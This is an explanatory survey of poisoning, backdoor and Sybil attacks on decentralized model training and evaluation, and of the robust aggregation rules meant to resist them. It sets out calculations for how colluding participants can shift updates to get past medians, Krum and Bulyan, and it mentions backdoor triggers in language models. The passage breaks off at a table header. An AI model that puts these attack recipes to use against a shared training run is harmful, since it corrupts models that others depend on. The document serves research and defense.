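# Poisoning and Sybil attacks on decentralized AI training and evaluation

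## What are decentralized training and evaluation, and how can they be attacked?

In decentralized training, computers that belong to many different owners jointly train one machine-learning model, usually over the ordinary internet. In decentralized evaluation, many independent parties submit scores or votes on models, and a formula combines them into a result. Conventionally, a single company owns every machine in the data center and has little reason to suspect what one machine sends to another. When anyone can join, a hostile participant can send contributions that make the model worse or plant hidden behavior in it (poisoning), and a single party can pose as many participants at once (a Sybil attack).

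Researchers have mostly relied on two kinds of defense. One combines contributions using rules that limit how much a few bad ones can change the result. The other ties a participant's influence to something an attacker cannot freely duplicate, such as a verified identity or a deposit of money.

### One training step

A neural network turns inputs into outputs by means of a long list of numbers, its parameters or weights, and training is the repeated adjustment of that list. For a language model, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, name four parts of each step: a forward pass, a loss computation, a backward pass and an optimizer step. In the forward pass the model processes a batch of text and assigns probabilities to what comes next at each point. The loss is one number that measures how badly those predictions missed the text that really follows. The backward pass computes,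 for every parameter, how fast the loss would rise if that parameter rose slightly. This list of slopes is the gradient. The optimizer then moves each parameter a small distance against its slope. In the simplest form,

w′ = w − ηg,

where w is the list of parameters before the step, w′ the list after it, g the gradient, and η (the learning rate) a small number that sets the length of the step.

A large model's gradient has billions of entries, one per parameter, and nothing in them proves that the sender computed the gradient from real data. Detecting a harmful gradient from its values is also hard. In *Byzantine Machine Learning*, Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) attribute this to the extremely high dimension and nonlinearity of neural networks, which give an attacker a vast space of possible manipulations.

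Data parallelism is the oldest way to spread a training step over several machines. Every machine holds a full copy of the model and computes a gradient on a different share of the batch. The machines then average their gradients, and all of them apply the same average. If the shares are equal, this gives the same step as one machine processing the whole batch, because the gradient of an average loss is the average of the gradients.

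### How strangers share the work

Federated learning extended this idea beyond the data center. McMahan, Moore and colleagues designed it for phones in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016), so that photos and messages could stay on their owners' devices. In each round, a server sends the current model to a random selection of participants. Each participant trains the model on its own data and returns only an update, meaning whatever it sends to change the model. The server averages the updates, giving a participant with n_k of the n training examples the weight n_k/n. Letting participants take many training steps per round cut the number of communication rounds by a factor of 10 to 100 in the paper's experiments.

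Two remarks in that paper matter for later work. One phone's data reflect one person's habits, so no participant's data represent the whole population. McMahan and colleagues also listed participants that "never respond or send corrupted updates" among the practical problems of a real deployment, which their study did not address.

Decentralized training of large language models is feasible only if participants communicate less. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that a 671-billion-parameter model would take 5,000 years to train if participants exchanged gradients at every step over home connections. Each participant therefore trains alone for a while (up to 500 steps in one experiment, with a small loss of quality) and then sends a pseudo-gradient, the difference between the model before and after those steps. The shared model is then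 updated with the average of the pseudo-gradients, much as it would be with an average of gradients. The function that combines all participants' updates into one is called the aggregation rule, and averaging is the simplest example.

A server is convenient, but participants can also exchange parameters directly. Each one averages its own parameters with those of a few others, so information spreads through the network round by round. *Robust and Efficient Collaborative Learning* (2025) studies a version of this in which each participant combines its own vector with those of several others at every step.

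All of these arrangements require each participant to hold the entire model. As Cruz notes in *Orion-100B*, a report from the company Macrocosmos, the memory of the smallest machine therefore limits the model's size, and a suitable machine for a 72-billion-parameter run costs about $50 an hour. Pipeline parallelism removes this limit by splitting the model's layers among machines. The first machine runs the first few layers on a piece of text and passes its intermediate values, called activations, to the next machine, which runs the next layers. The last machine computes the loss, and gradients then travel back along the same route. This lets a participant join with a single graphics processor, for as little as $1.25 an hour by Cruz's figures. Macrocosmos ran its own 100-billion-parameter trial on rented machines and has not yet opened a run of that size to outside participants.

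The form of decentralized training that requires the least communication exchanges only text. In reinforcement learning, a later phase of training, a model writes many attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and the trainer adjusts the model to make the better attempts more likely. Outsiders can write the attempts, which takes much of the computing time, because this step needs no exchange of gradients. According to Epoch AI, more than 800 machines generated attempts for a 32-billion-parameter model in INTELLECT-2, a training run by the company Prime Intellect.

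Strangers have already trained large language models together in open runs. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports a 72-billion-parameter model from a run that anyone with the hardware could join. Avraham and colleagues describe Pluralis-8B, an 8.6-billion-parameter model trained over 40 days on machines from 330 contributors. Neither model is near the frontier. According to *ImportAI 449* (2026), the larger one is roughly what a user would have been pleased with in 2023 or 2024.

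### Decentralized evaluation

Open projects often let participants help decide which contributions to include in the model. A validator is a participant that scores other participants' work, for instance by checking whether an update lowers the model's loss on some sample text. The scores can determine whose updates are used and who gets paid.

Competitions apply the same idea to whole models. dendriteholdings' *Teutonic-I 10B* describes a contest that ran from June 2 to August 10, 2026, in which independent contributors trained models to challenge the best one so far. A challenger replaced the best model only if it achieved a statistically robust reduction in loss, which happened in 203 of 2,163 duels.

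In networks that sell models' answers, several evaluators may grade the same answer, and the network must combine their grades. *Adaptive and Robust Cost-Aware Proof of Quality for Decentralized LLM Inference Networks* (2026) treats a dishonest evaluator as equivalent to a dishonest trainer, because a false grade enters an average just as a false gradient does. Public model rankings use votes from a larger crowd of visitors, who compare answers from two unnamed models and choose the better one. A statistical formula converts the votes into a ranking.

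### What an attacker controls, knows and wants

An attacker's power depends first on what it controls. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes data poisoning, in which the attacker alters the training data but the victim does the training, from model poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the training procedure. Most outsiders attacking an ordinary company can only poison its data. In decentralized training, every participant runs part of the procedure on its own machine, so an attacker can ignore the data and send whatever numbers serve its purpose. It can also falsify activations in a pipeline, or scores or votes in an evaluation.

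Attackers can easily get information about these systems. A participant that trains the whole model must first receive it. Open projects such as Agora publish their code, which can help an attacker learn the defense and design an attack around it, known as an adaptive attack. Seeing what honest participants send also helps an attacker, and in some runs, including the one that Lidin and colleagues describe, participants routinely download one another's updates.

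Then there is the number of identities. *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* (2026) assumes an adversary that can create any number of accounts, coordinate them all, and either send the same update from each or vary the updates slightly so that they pass for honest ones. The reward for doing so is direct, because aggregation rules weight participants by their number or by the amount of data they declare. (An attacker with one account can exploit the second weighting simply by lying about how much data it has.)

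Attackers have different aims, and a defense against one kind of attack may not stop another. Untargeted poisoning aims to make the model worse in general. Something similar happened to Macrocosmos in June 2025, when it let anyone join a 15-billion-parameter training run. According to Cruz, the system "fell over almost immediately" from a combination of overload and adversarial attacks. A backdoor is hidden behavior that appears only on inputs the attacker chose. In early attacks on language models, the trigger was a stray string such as "cf" in the text. Fendley and colleagues measure a backdoor attack by its success rate, which is the share of test cases in which the intended behavior appears, and by the model's performance on clean inputs, which should stay normal to avoid suspicion. Untargeted poisoning therefore shows up in the loss, but attackers design backdoors so that they don't.

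Other attackers want money or status and don't aim to damage the model. They may copy another participant's update, or submit the same work under several names to be paid more than once. In evaluation, they may try to raise their own model's rank or lower a rival's.

### Byzantine participants, Sybil identities and collusion

Researchers call a participant Byzantine if it may send anything, through malice or fault, and may coordinate with others. The term comes from older work on fault tolerance in distributed computing. It covers both a saboteur and a machine that returns garbage because its memory is broken, and it describes how an identity behaves, regardless of who owns it. By convention, n is the number of participants and f is the number that are Byzantine.

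In a Sybil attack, one party secretly runs several identities, which need not send anything harmful. *Trustless Federated Learning at Edge-Scale* (2025) lists Byzantine contributors, who submit malicious updates, separately from Sybil attackers, who create multiple identities to claim the same reward repeatedly or to gain voting power. Collusion, in the strict sense, is coordination among parties that really are distinct. An identity check that catches false accounts will not catch colluders, because each one uses its own real identity.

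The risk from coordinated attackers depends largely on how much it costs to create an identity. *XFED* (2026) argues that collusion is impractical in large deployments because an attacker would need to control about 200,000 devices in a system of a million. That is persuasive if each device is a real person's phone. But as *XFED* also acknowledges, unless the system verifies who is joining, an attacker can run fake participants in emulators or virtual machines at relatively low cost and coordinate them without breaking into anything. John Douceur proved in 2002 that without a trusted authority to vouch for identities, such attacks remain possible under any realistic assumptions. The figure of 200,000 also assumes a million devices, and some systems are much smaller. Covenant-72B combined about 17 updates per round on average, so nine would have made a majority.

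### Why averaging fails

Suppose ten participants each send a single number, the update to one parameter. Nine are honest and send 1. The tenth sends −99. The mean is

(9 × 1 − 99) / 10 = −9,

so the parameter moves in the wrong direction, nine times as far as it should have moved in the right one. Nothing about −9 is special. If the honest updates sum to S, an attacker who wants the mean to equal some target T sends nT − S, and the mean lands on T exactly. One Byzantine participant is enough to corrupt an average arbitrarily, as *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (2026) notes of ordinary distributed training.

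The attacker has less influence on the median. When the ten numbers are sorted, the median is the midpoint of the middle two, which is 1. It would still be 1 if the attacker had sent minus a million. For a real model, the median can be computed separately for each parameter. The median is the standard first example of a robust aggregation rule, one whose error stays bounded when f of the n updates are arbitrary.

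If the hostile party registers eleven identities instead of one, the rule receives twenty numbers, nine of them 1 and eleven of them −99. The median is −99, because the tenth and eleventh numbers in order are both −99. Ten identities would have been enough. The mean is −54, so the robust rule does worse than the naive one. The attacker could have moved the median to any other value by submitting that value instead. The median is still computed correctly, but it protects whoever holds a majority of identities, which is now the attacker.

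Most defenses therefore rest on two assumptions, the first of which is that a majority of participants are honest. Bareilles and colleagues state this as n − 2f > 0 and show that no aggregation rule can be robust without it. If ten participants send 1 and ten send −99, for example, either group could be the honest one, and a rule based only on these numbers cannot distinguish them. Systems without a server need a similar condition to hold for the vectors that each participant combines. This condition is harder to check because no one sees all the participants at once.

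The second assumption is that honest updates resemble one another. The guarantees that Bareilles and colleagues analyze limit a rule's error only in proportion to the spread of the honest updates around their mean, so they weaken as honest participants disagree more. Suppose again that there are nine honest participants, but their data differ, so that five send 0 and four send 10. A single Byzantine participant can keep the median at 0 by sending 0, or raise it to 5 by sending 10. Either way, it sends the same number as several honest participants.

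## How do robust aggregation rules work, and what do they guarantee?

A robust aggregation rule estimates the average of the honest updates when nobody knows which updates are honest. The median does this for single numbers. But a model's update is a long list of numbers, and there are several ways to extend the median to lists.

We can illustrate all of these rules with seven participants training a two-parameter model, so each update is a pair of numbers. Five are honest and send (2, 2), (1, 2), (3, 2), (2, 1) and (2, 3), which average to (2, 2). The other two are Byzantine and both send (9, −5), which moves the plain average of all seven updates to (4, 0).

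### Rules that treat each parameter separately

The coordinate-wise median takes the median of each parameter on its own:

output_k = median(x_1k, …, x_nk),

where x_ik is the value that participant i sends for parameter k. In the example, the first values in order are 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 9 and 9, and the second values are −5, −5, 1, 2, 2, 2 and 3. The middle value is 2 both times, so the result is (2, 2).

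The coordinate-wise trimmed mean discards the f largest and the f smallest values for each parameter and averages the rest:

output_k = (sum of the n − 2f middle values) / (n − 2f).

With f = 2, the first parameter becomes (2 + 2 + 3)/3 = 2.33 and the second (1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1.67. *Heterogeneity-calibrated Byzantine-robust distributed composite quantile regression* (2026) gives a short counting argument for why trimming works. If a Byzantine value is larger than every honest one, it is among the f largest, so the rule discards it. The same holds at the lower end. Any Byzantine value that survives therefore lies between two honest values.

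Both rules need little computation. Sorting n numbers for each of d parameters takes on the order of nd log n operations, and the parameters can be split across several machines.

Whoever sets up a trimmed mean must choose f in advance, and the choice has to be right for the participants who are active in each round, as *Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning* (2026) points out. Suppose that 20 of 100 registered participants are Byzantine and that each round draws ten at random. In about one round in 40, at least five of the ten will be Byzantine, and no rule can offer a guarantee for that round. (The round may still go well, since the damage also depends on what the attackers send.)

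Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, worked out how accurate the two rules are when all honest data come from the same source. If each of n participants holds s examples and a share α of the participants is Byzantine, the trimmed mean's error is of the order

α/√s + 1/√(ns),

ignoring logarithmic factors. The second term is ordinary sampling error, which would remain without any attackers. The first is the price of the attack, and recruiting more participants does not reduce it if the Byzantine share stays the same. The median has an additional error term of 1/s but needs weaker assumptions about the data.

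Treating parameters separately can discard useful updates even when everyone is honest. If three participants send (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the coordinate-wise median is (0, 0, 0), so the model does not change. Because this method ignores how parameters relate to each other, an attacker can also send values that look normal individually but are unusual in combination.

### Rules that compare whole updates

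The geometric median is the point y with the smallest total distance to all the updates:

output = the y that minimizes ‖y − x_1‖ + … + ‖y − x_n‖,

where ‖v‖ is the length of v, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Minimizing the sum of squared distances would give the ordinary average, in which a distant update pulls harder than a near one. Without the squares, every update pulls equally hard however far away it is. In the example the result is about (2.31, 1.69). There is no general formula for it, so a computer approaches it by repeated passes over the data, each costing about nd operations. The rule needs no estimate of f. That is one reason why *RoPoLL* (2026), which combines the scores of several AI judges, uses it in preference to the median and trimmed mean.

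*Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) introduced Krum, a rule that selects one of the submitted updates, after showing why a simpler rule fails. The simpler rule picks the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others, which is always the update closest to the average. Suppose five honest participants send the numbers 1, 2, 2, 2 and 3, and two colluders send 50 and 10. The average is 70/7 = 10, so the rule picks 10. The first colluder's 50 is not selected, but it moves the average to the second colluder's number. By choosing different numbers, the colluders could make the rule pick any value they wanted.

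Krum prevents this by ignoring distant updates when it scores each one. The score of update i is

s(i) = sum of ‖x_i − x_j‖² over the n − f − 2 updates closest to x_i,

and the update with the lowest score wins. In the colluders' example, each update now answers only to its three nearest neighbors. The number 10 scores 49 + 64 + 64 = 177, a 2 scores 0 + 0 + 1 = 1, and Krum picks 2. In the two-parameter example it picks (2, 2), with a score of 3. (The name is that of a Bulgarian khan who fought the Byzantine Empire.)

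The original analysis of Krum requires n to be at least 2f + 3. Krum compares every pair of updates, so its running time is on the order of n²(d + log n). With 20 participants, it computes 190 distances, each a sum over every parameter. Blanchard and colleagues also considered searching for the most tightly clustered group of n − f updates. This is more robust but quickly becomes impractical, because there are 4,845 such groups for n = 20 and f = 4, and about 17 trillion for n = 100 and f = 10.

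MultiKrum computes the same scores and averages the m updates with the lowest ones:

output = (1/m) × (sum of the m lowest-scoring updates).

*Byzantine Accountability Without Consensus* (2026) notes that m = 1 gives Krum and m = n gives the plain average, so m sets how selective the rule is. In the example, m = n − f = 5 keeps exactly the five honest updates and returns (2, 2). The additional averaging takes little computation.

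### Limiting the length of updates

Norm clipping keeps every update but shortens the long ones before averaging. It replaces each update x_i with

x_i × min(1, τ/‖x_i‖),

so an update longer than the threshold τ keeps its direction and shrinks to length τ. This costs about nd operations.

The threshold τ is hard to choose. In experiments on handwritten digits with 15 participants, *Adaptive Gradient Clipping for Robust Federated Learning* (2024) found that a good fixed threshold depended on the attack, the number of attackers and how much the honest participants' data differed, none of which operators know in advance. *An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning* (2023) sets the threshold to the median length of the submitted updates, which a minority of attackers cannot push beyond the range of honest lengths. In the two-parameter example, the median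 length is 3.61, so clipping shrinks the Byzantine updates from (9, −5) to about (3.15, −1.75), and the average becomes (2.33, 0.93).

| Rule | Result in the example | Distance from honest average | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | (4, 0) | 2.83 | nd |
| Coordinate-wise median | (2, 2) | 0 | nd log n |
| Trimmed mean, f = 2 | (2.33, 1.67) | 0.47 | nd log n |
| Geometric median | (2.31, 1.69) | 0.44 | nd per pass |
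| Krum | (2, 2) | 0 | n²(d + log n) |
| MultiKrum, m = 5 | (2, 2) | 0 | n²(d + log n) |
| Norm clipping | (2.33, 0.93) | 1.12 | nd |

The zeros overstate how well these rules work, because the honest updates in this example are symmetric and the attackers are crude. A fair comparison needs the worst case for each rule.

### The robustness coefficient

Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, proposed a common measure. They call a rule (f, κ)-robust if its squared error is never more than κ times the spread of the honest updates, whatever the Byzantine participants send. A rule that satisfies this for κ = 6 also satisfies it for κ = 100, so Bareilles and colleagues define the robustness coefficient κ* as the smallest value that works:

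κ* = the largest possible value of ‖F(x_1, …, x_n) − x̄_S‖² / spread(S).

Here F is the rule, S is any group of n − f updates, x̄_S is the group's average, and spread(S) is the average squared distance of its members from x̄_S. The maximum covers every possible set of updates and every group S, because any group of that size might be the honest one.

In the two-parameter example, the honest spread is (0 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1)/5 = 0.8. The trimmed mean's squared error is 0.22, which is 0.28 times the spread. The plain average's squared error is 8, which is 10 times the spread. The attackers could raise this second ratio without limit by sending larger numbers, so averaging has an infinite κ*.

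Norm clipping followed by averaging also fails to bound the error by the spread of the honest updates. Suppose that 16 honest participants all send 1 and four Byzantine ones send −1. All the updates have the same length, so clipping at the median length changes nothing, and the average is 0.6 instead of 1. The error is 0.4 even though the honest updates are identical. Clipping prevents an attacker from dominating the average with a very large update, but the attacker can still shift the average with an update of normal length in the wrong direction.

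A variant called centered clipping shortens each update's difference from a running estimate of the honest average, rather than the update itself. According to *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022), the original guarantee for centered clipping required knowing the honest variance in advance and covered only f < n/9.7. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* introduces a related rule with κ = 2f/(n − 3f), valid when fewer than a third of the participants are Byzantine.

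### What κ means for training

The coefficient describes a single round, but Allouah and colleagues proved that it also limits the result of a whole training run. If the rule is (f, κ)-robust and the spread of the honest gradients never exceeds G², then after T steps training has found a model at which

(slope of the honest participants' average loss)² ≤ 4κG² + C/T.

The constant C depends on how smooth the loss is and how high it was at the start. The goal of training is a slope of zero, where no small change to the parameters would reduce the loss. More steps shrink the second term toward zero but leave the first unchanged. The first term is half as large for a rule with half the κ. If the honest participants have identical gradients, G is zero, and training succeeds with any finite κ.

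In the worst case, no algorithm can avoid an error of order (f/n)G², and rules whose κ is proportional to f/n come within a constant factor of this limit. The trimmed mean does so as long as the Byzantine share stays clearly below half. Krum and the two medians don't achieve this, because their κ stays above 1/3 even when only one participant in a thousand is Byzantine. Allouah and colleagues fix this by adding a preprocessing step called nearest-neighbor mixing.

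The theorem assumes that each honest participant computes its gradient on all of its data at every step. In practice, participants use small random batches, and the resulting noise adds to the spread among their gradients. Blanchard and colleagues' original proof for Krum allowed only noise that was small compared with the gradient. For n = 20 and f = 4, a typical honest gradient must differ from the true one by at most about a tenth of the true gradient's length. Larger batches reduce the noise, but the true gradient shrinks as training converges, so the condition eventually fails. Farhadkhani and colleagues removed this condition by having participants send running averages of their gradients, known as momentum, which bring honest updates closer together over time.

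### The best that any rule can do

No rule can have a κ below f/(n − 2f). Allouah and colleagues prove this using only zeros and ones. Suppose that 16 of 20 participants send 0 and four send 1. If the 16 are the honest ones, their spread is zero, so a robust rule must return exactly 0. But the four that sent 1 might be honest, along with 12 of the others. The rule receives the same 20 numbers in both cases, so it returns 0 again. The honest average is now 4/16 = 0.25, which gives the rule a squared error of 0.0625. This is one third of the spread, 0.1875, and f/(n − 2f) is also one third when n = 20 and f = 4.

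The bound rises quickly with the number of attackers. *A Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Nesterov's Momentum* (2025) lists it as 0.33 for a Byzantine share of 20%, 0.75 for 30% and 2 for 40%. With nine Byzantine participants out of 20, it reaches 9/2 = 4.5. Since κ compares squared distances, even an ideal rule may miss the honest average by about 2.1 (√4.5) times the typical distance between an honest update and that average. At f = 10 the formula divides by zero, because a rule can no longer distinguish the honest half of the participants from the Byzantine half.

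### Twenty participants

For n = 20, the formulas from Allouah and colleagues, Bareilles and colleagues, and *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* give the following ranges for each rule's κ*.

| Rule | f = 4 | f = 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum for any rule | 0.33 | 4.5 |
| New clipping rule | 0.33 to 1.0 | no guarantee |
| Trimmed mean | 0.33 to 2.7 | 4.5 to 149 |
| MultiKrum, m = n − f | 1.33 to 4.4 | 4.5 to 32 |
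| Coordinate-wise or geometric median | 1.0 to 7.1 | 4.5 to 121 |
| Krum | 1.29 to 7.8 | 4.5 to 32 |

A user can rely on the upper end of each range, while the lower end comes from specific bad cases. Most of the ranges overlap, so they don't identify the best rule, but they do show that the new clipping rule has a better worst case than Krum or MultiKrum with four Byzantine participants. Bareilles and colleagues leave the exact values for the medians and the trimmed mean as an open problem.

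Krum's error has an upper bound because an update with a low score must be close to many honest updates, even if an attacker sent it. In the version that Bareilles and colleagues analyze, the score of x_i is computed from its distances to the 16 nearest updates, including x_i itself. At most four updates are Byzantine, so at least 12 of those 16 are honest. The resulting bound is (√2 + 1)²(n − f)/(n − 2f), or 7.8 here, slightly better than the 8 that Allouah and colleagues had obtained.

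MultiKrum's lower bound comes from an example in which it keeps Byzantine participants and discards honest ones. Four honest participants send −1, twelve send 0, and four Byzantine participants send a number just below 1. The Byzantine numbers are slightly closer to 0 than the −1s are, so MultiKrum discards the −1s and averages the rest. The result is close to 0.25, while the honest average is −0.25. The squared error is therefore about 0.25, and the spread of the honest values is 0.1875, which gives a ratio of about 1.33.

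Practitioners have long preferred MultiKrum to Krum because it performs better in experiments, both in speed and in robustness. Averaging many updates also cancels much of the random noise that a single selected update carries. Yet the original Krum paper offered no robustness analysis of MultiKrum, and Bareilles and colleagues present theirs, from 2026, as the first proof that it is robust. For m = n − f they show that

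κ* ≤ (n − f)/(n − 2f) × (√((n − 2f)/(n − f)) + √(2f/(n − f)) + f/(n − f))²,

as long as this is below Krum's bound, which holds for every m. When attackers are few, the guarantee starts to improve on Krum's once m exceeds about 17% of n.

The claim that the 2026 bound is the first needs qualifying, because an appendix to Farhadkhani and colleagues' 2022 paper already bounds the error of the same rule. The older bound is proportional to the widest gap between any two honest updates instead of their average spread. The squared gap can be up to 2(n − f) times the spread, so the older bound also implies a finite κ, but one that grows with the number of participants. This κ is about 9.3 for n = 20 and f = 4 and about 93 for n = 200 and f = 40, while the 2026 bound is 4.4 in both cases.

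The new result therefore gives MultiKrum a useful guarantee but doesn't prove that it is better than Krum. With four Byzantine participants, Krum's κ* could be as low as 1.29 and MultiKrum's as high as 4.4.

### Errors that stay within the bound

All these guarantees limit how far the result can be from the honest average, but not what an error of that size can do to the model. In an example from *Fall of Empires* (2019), three honest participants send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, which average to 0.1, and two Byzantine ones send −4 and −2. The median is −0.1, which is an honest participant's value and well within the guaranteed distance. But it has the opposite sign from the honest average, so the model moves in the wrong direction.

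In a large model, the permitted error can also fall on very few parameters. Suppose a model has a million parameters and honest updates typically differ from their average by 0.01 in each. The spread is then 1,000,000 × 0.01² = 100. A rule with κ = 1 may be off by a distance of √100 = 10, and nothing in the definition prevents the whole error from landing on one parameter, where it would be a thousand times the usual difference. *A Little Is Enough* (2019) describes how an attacker can exploit this weakness in Krum by changing one parameter greatly while barely altering the update's distance from the others. Bulyan, which came after Krum, adds a trimmed mean to Krum's selection for this reason.

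Coordinate-wise rules have the opposite problem, because small errors in every parameter add up. Unless the honest updates follow a fairly regular distribution, the total error for a model with d parameters can be √d times larger than the best achievable, or 1,000 times larger for a million parameters, according to *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022).

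An update that is close to the others can still be malicious. In *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* (2018), one of ten participants was an attacker that designed its updates to serve its own aim while keeping the model's ordinary loss low. Krum selected the attacker's update in 26 of 40 steps. The attacker achieved its aim, and the model still performed well.

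## How do coordinated attackers get past medians and distance filters?

Robust rules discard or weaken unusual updates, so coordinated attackers agree on one update that lies within the spread of the honest ones and errs in the same direction every round. Their errors add up over the rounds. Honest updates also miss the true gradient, because each participant computes on a different batch of data, but those errors point in different directions and largely cancel.

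### How far attackers can lean

*A Little Is Enough* calculates how far attackers can lean and still control the median. For a single parameter, let μ be the mean of the honest values and σ their standard deviation, a measure of how far they typically lie from the mean. All f attackers send the same value, μ + zσ. This value becomes the median if enough honest participants happen to lie even further out. The number of such unwitting supporters that the attackers need is

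s = ⌊n/2 + 1⌋ − f,

where the brackets mean rounding down. If the honest values follow a normal distribution, the attackers choose z so that

φ(z) = (n − f − s)/(n − f),

where φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z standard deviations.

With 50 participants, 12 of them Byzantine, the attackers need 26 − 12 = 14 supporters among the 38 honest participants. The other 24 should lie below the attackers' value, so φ(z) = 24/38 = 0.63 and z is about 0.34. In sorted order, the 24 lower honest values come first, followed by the 12 identical Byzantine values in places 25 to 36. The median of 50 numbers is the midpoint of the 25th and 26th, so it equals the value the attackers sent.

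The paper's preprint divides by n instead of n − f, which treats the attackers' values as if they were scattered like honest ones and gives 0.72 and a shift of 0.58. A reviewer in the published NeurIPS reviews (2019) and *Aggressive or Imperceptible, or Both* (2024) both count only the honest participants in the formula. In practice, the difference matters little to the attackers. Even if all 12 sent enormous numbers, the median would move by only about 0.40σ, so they lose very little by staying inconspicuous.

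The same update also gets past Krum, which scores each update by adding up its 36 smallest squared distances to other updates and selects the one with the lowest score. The squared distances below are in units of dσ², where d is the number of parameters, and assume that the noise in different parameters is independent. Two honest updates are about 2 apart, because each has its own noise. The attackers' update has the shift but no noise, so it is 1 + 0.34² = 1.12 from each honest update and 0 from its copies. An attacker's update therefore scores 25 × 1.12 = 28, while an honest one scores 12 × 1.12 + 24 × 2 = 61, so Krum selects the attackers' update.

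These results are consistent with the theorems about robust rules. The attack causes a squared error of 0.34² = 0.12 times the honest spread, but no rule can have a robustness coefficient below 12/26 = 0.46 in this case, so even the best possible rule's guarantee would allow an error this large.

The attackers also do not need to see what honest participants send. They can compute 12 honest updates on their own data and estimate μ and σ from those.

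### What the tests found

The preprint tested the attack on small image classifiers trained by 51 participants. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small color photographs in ten classes, the model reached 59.6% accuracy without an attack. When 20% of the participants were Byzantine and shifted every parameter by one standard deviation, accuracy dropped by 66% with Krum, 52% with Bulyan, 45% with a trimmed mean and 28% with plain averaging. These must be relative drops, since accuracy started at only 59.6%. With Krum, 5% of participants were enough to cause a 33% drop. The published abstract reports a 50% loss of accuracy on three image datasets with fewer than 25% of participants colluding.

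Plain averaging did best because the honest 80% diluted the shift to a fifth of its size. But an operator can hardly rely on averaging, because the attackers could have one member send a huge update and ruin the average.

These tests used much larger shifts than the formula allows. For 12 attackers among 51 participants, the formula gives 0.36σ, but the experiments used 1σ on CIFAR-10 and 1.5σ on handwritten digits. They show that a consistent shift does damage, but not that the calculated shift is large enough. *FedSECA* (2024) found the calculated shift ineffective in a setting modeled on collaborating institutions, and used a shift slightly above 1σ instead. However, another experiment in the preprint suggests that modest shifts can be harmful. When every participant shifted its parameters by 0.5σ and the server used plain averaging, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 59.6% to 28.4%. On the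 easier digits, it fell only from 96.1% to 89.0%.

### Why Bulyan did not solve the problem

Bulyan was a response to the attack on Krum described earlier, which makes a huge change to one parameter while keeping the update's total distance from the others ordinary. *Cronus* (2019) explains that this ordinary distance grows with √d, where d is the number of parameters, so an attacker can change one parameter by more in a larger model without exceeding it.

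*FedGraM* (2025) describes Bulyan's two steps for combining updates from n participants, up to f of whom are attackers. Bulyan first runs Krum repeatedly, selecting one update each time and removing it from the pool, until it has selected n − 2f updates. Then, for each parameter, it finds the median of the selected values and averages the n − 4f values closest to it. A huge value in one parameter is far from that median, so the second step removes it. However, Bulyan has a stricter limit on attackers, n ≥ 4f + 3. With 51 participants and f = 12, it selects 27 updates and averages only three values per parameter.

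Bulyan's first step can make it more vulnerable to a small shift in every parameter. Krum tends to select the attackers' updates, so all 12 may survive alongside 15 honest ones. To control the median of these 27, the attackers need only two honest updates to lie at least as far out in the same direction. They can therefore shift each parameter by about 1.1σ, compared with 0.36σ without the selection step. This helps explain why Bulyan did worse than the trimmed mean on CIFAR-10.

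### Pushing the model backward

Attackers can also shift their updates in a direction that undoes the honest participants' work. The inner product of two updates is the sum of the products of their matching entries. A small enough training step reduces the loss if the combined update has a positive inner product with the true gradient, and increases it if the inner product is negative. To make it negative, *Fall of Empires* has every attacker send −ε times the honest average, where ε is a positive number chosen to suit the aggregation rule.

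Against Krum, ε should be small. In the paper's example, six honest participants send 0, 0.02, 0.14, 0.26, 0.38 and 0.5, which average to 0.22, and three attackers all send −0.1. Krum scores each number by adding up the squared distances to its four nearest neighbors, then selects the number with the lowest score. The attackers' number scores 0.0244 because two of its neighbors are identical copies at distance zero. The best honest number, 0, scores 0.0304. Krum therefore selects −0.1, which moves the model in the opposite direction from the honest average.

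Attackers should choose a large ε against the median. With 13 honest participants and 12 attackers who all send very low values, the median is the lowest honest value. On average, this value is at least σ/√12 = 0.29σ below the honest mean, whatever the distribution of the noise, and about 1.7σ below it if the noise is normal. The true gradient shrinks as training approaches its goal while the noise remains, so the attack gets easier, and at some point the lowest honest value will usually have the wrong sign.

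The experiments used CIFAR-10 and 25 participants, with 12 attackers (48%) against the median and 11 (44%) against Krum, nearly the largest shares the two rules are meant to tolerate. The median failed for every positive ε tested, and Krum failed for values up to 1 but held when ε was 10. The paper reports these results as training curves rather than percentages. Earlier tests had missed the weakness because they used cruder attacks. In the original test of Krum, for example, attackers sent the opposite of the gradient at a very large scale, which Krum easily rejects.

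### Attacks that search for the worst update

*Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (Fang, Cao and colleagues, 2019) replaced fixed recipes with an optimization problem that the attackers solve in every round. They look for the updates that move the model furthest against the direction it would otherwise have taken.

To get past Krum, the attackers start from the current model and move every parameter against its expected direction by the same amount, λ. They begin with a large λ and halve it until a simulated Krum selects the resulting model. One attacker sends that model, and the others send near-copies to make Krum more likely to select it.

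For the trimmed mean, the best attack is simpler. If a parameter is about to rise, all the attackers send values just below the lowest honest one. The rule discards all of these values, but also an equal number of the highest honest ones. With 20 attackers among 100 participants and normally distributed honest values, the remaining values average about 0.42 standard deviations below the honest mean.

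Fang and colleagues tested these attacks with 100 participants, 20 of them Byzantine. The data differed moderately from one participant to another. The table gives the percentage of test images that the final neural network misclassified. Attackers with partial knowledge saw only the data and updates of the participants they controlled.

| Dataset | Rule | No attack | Flipped labels | Partial knowledge | Full knowledge |
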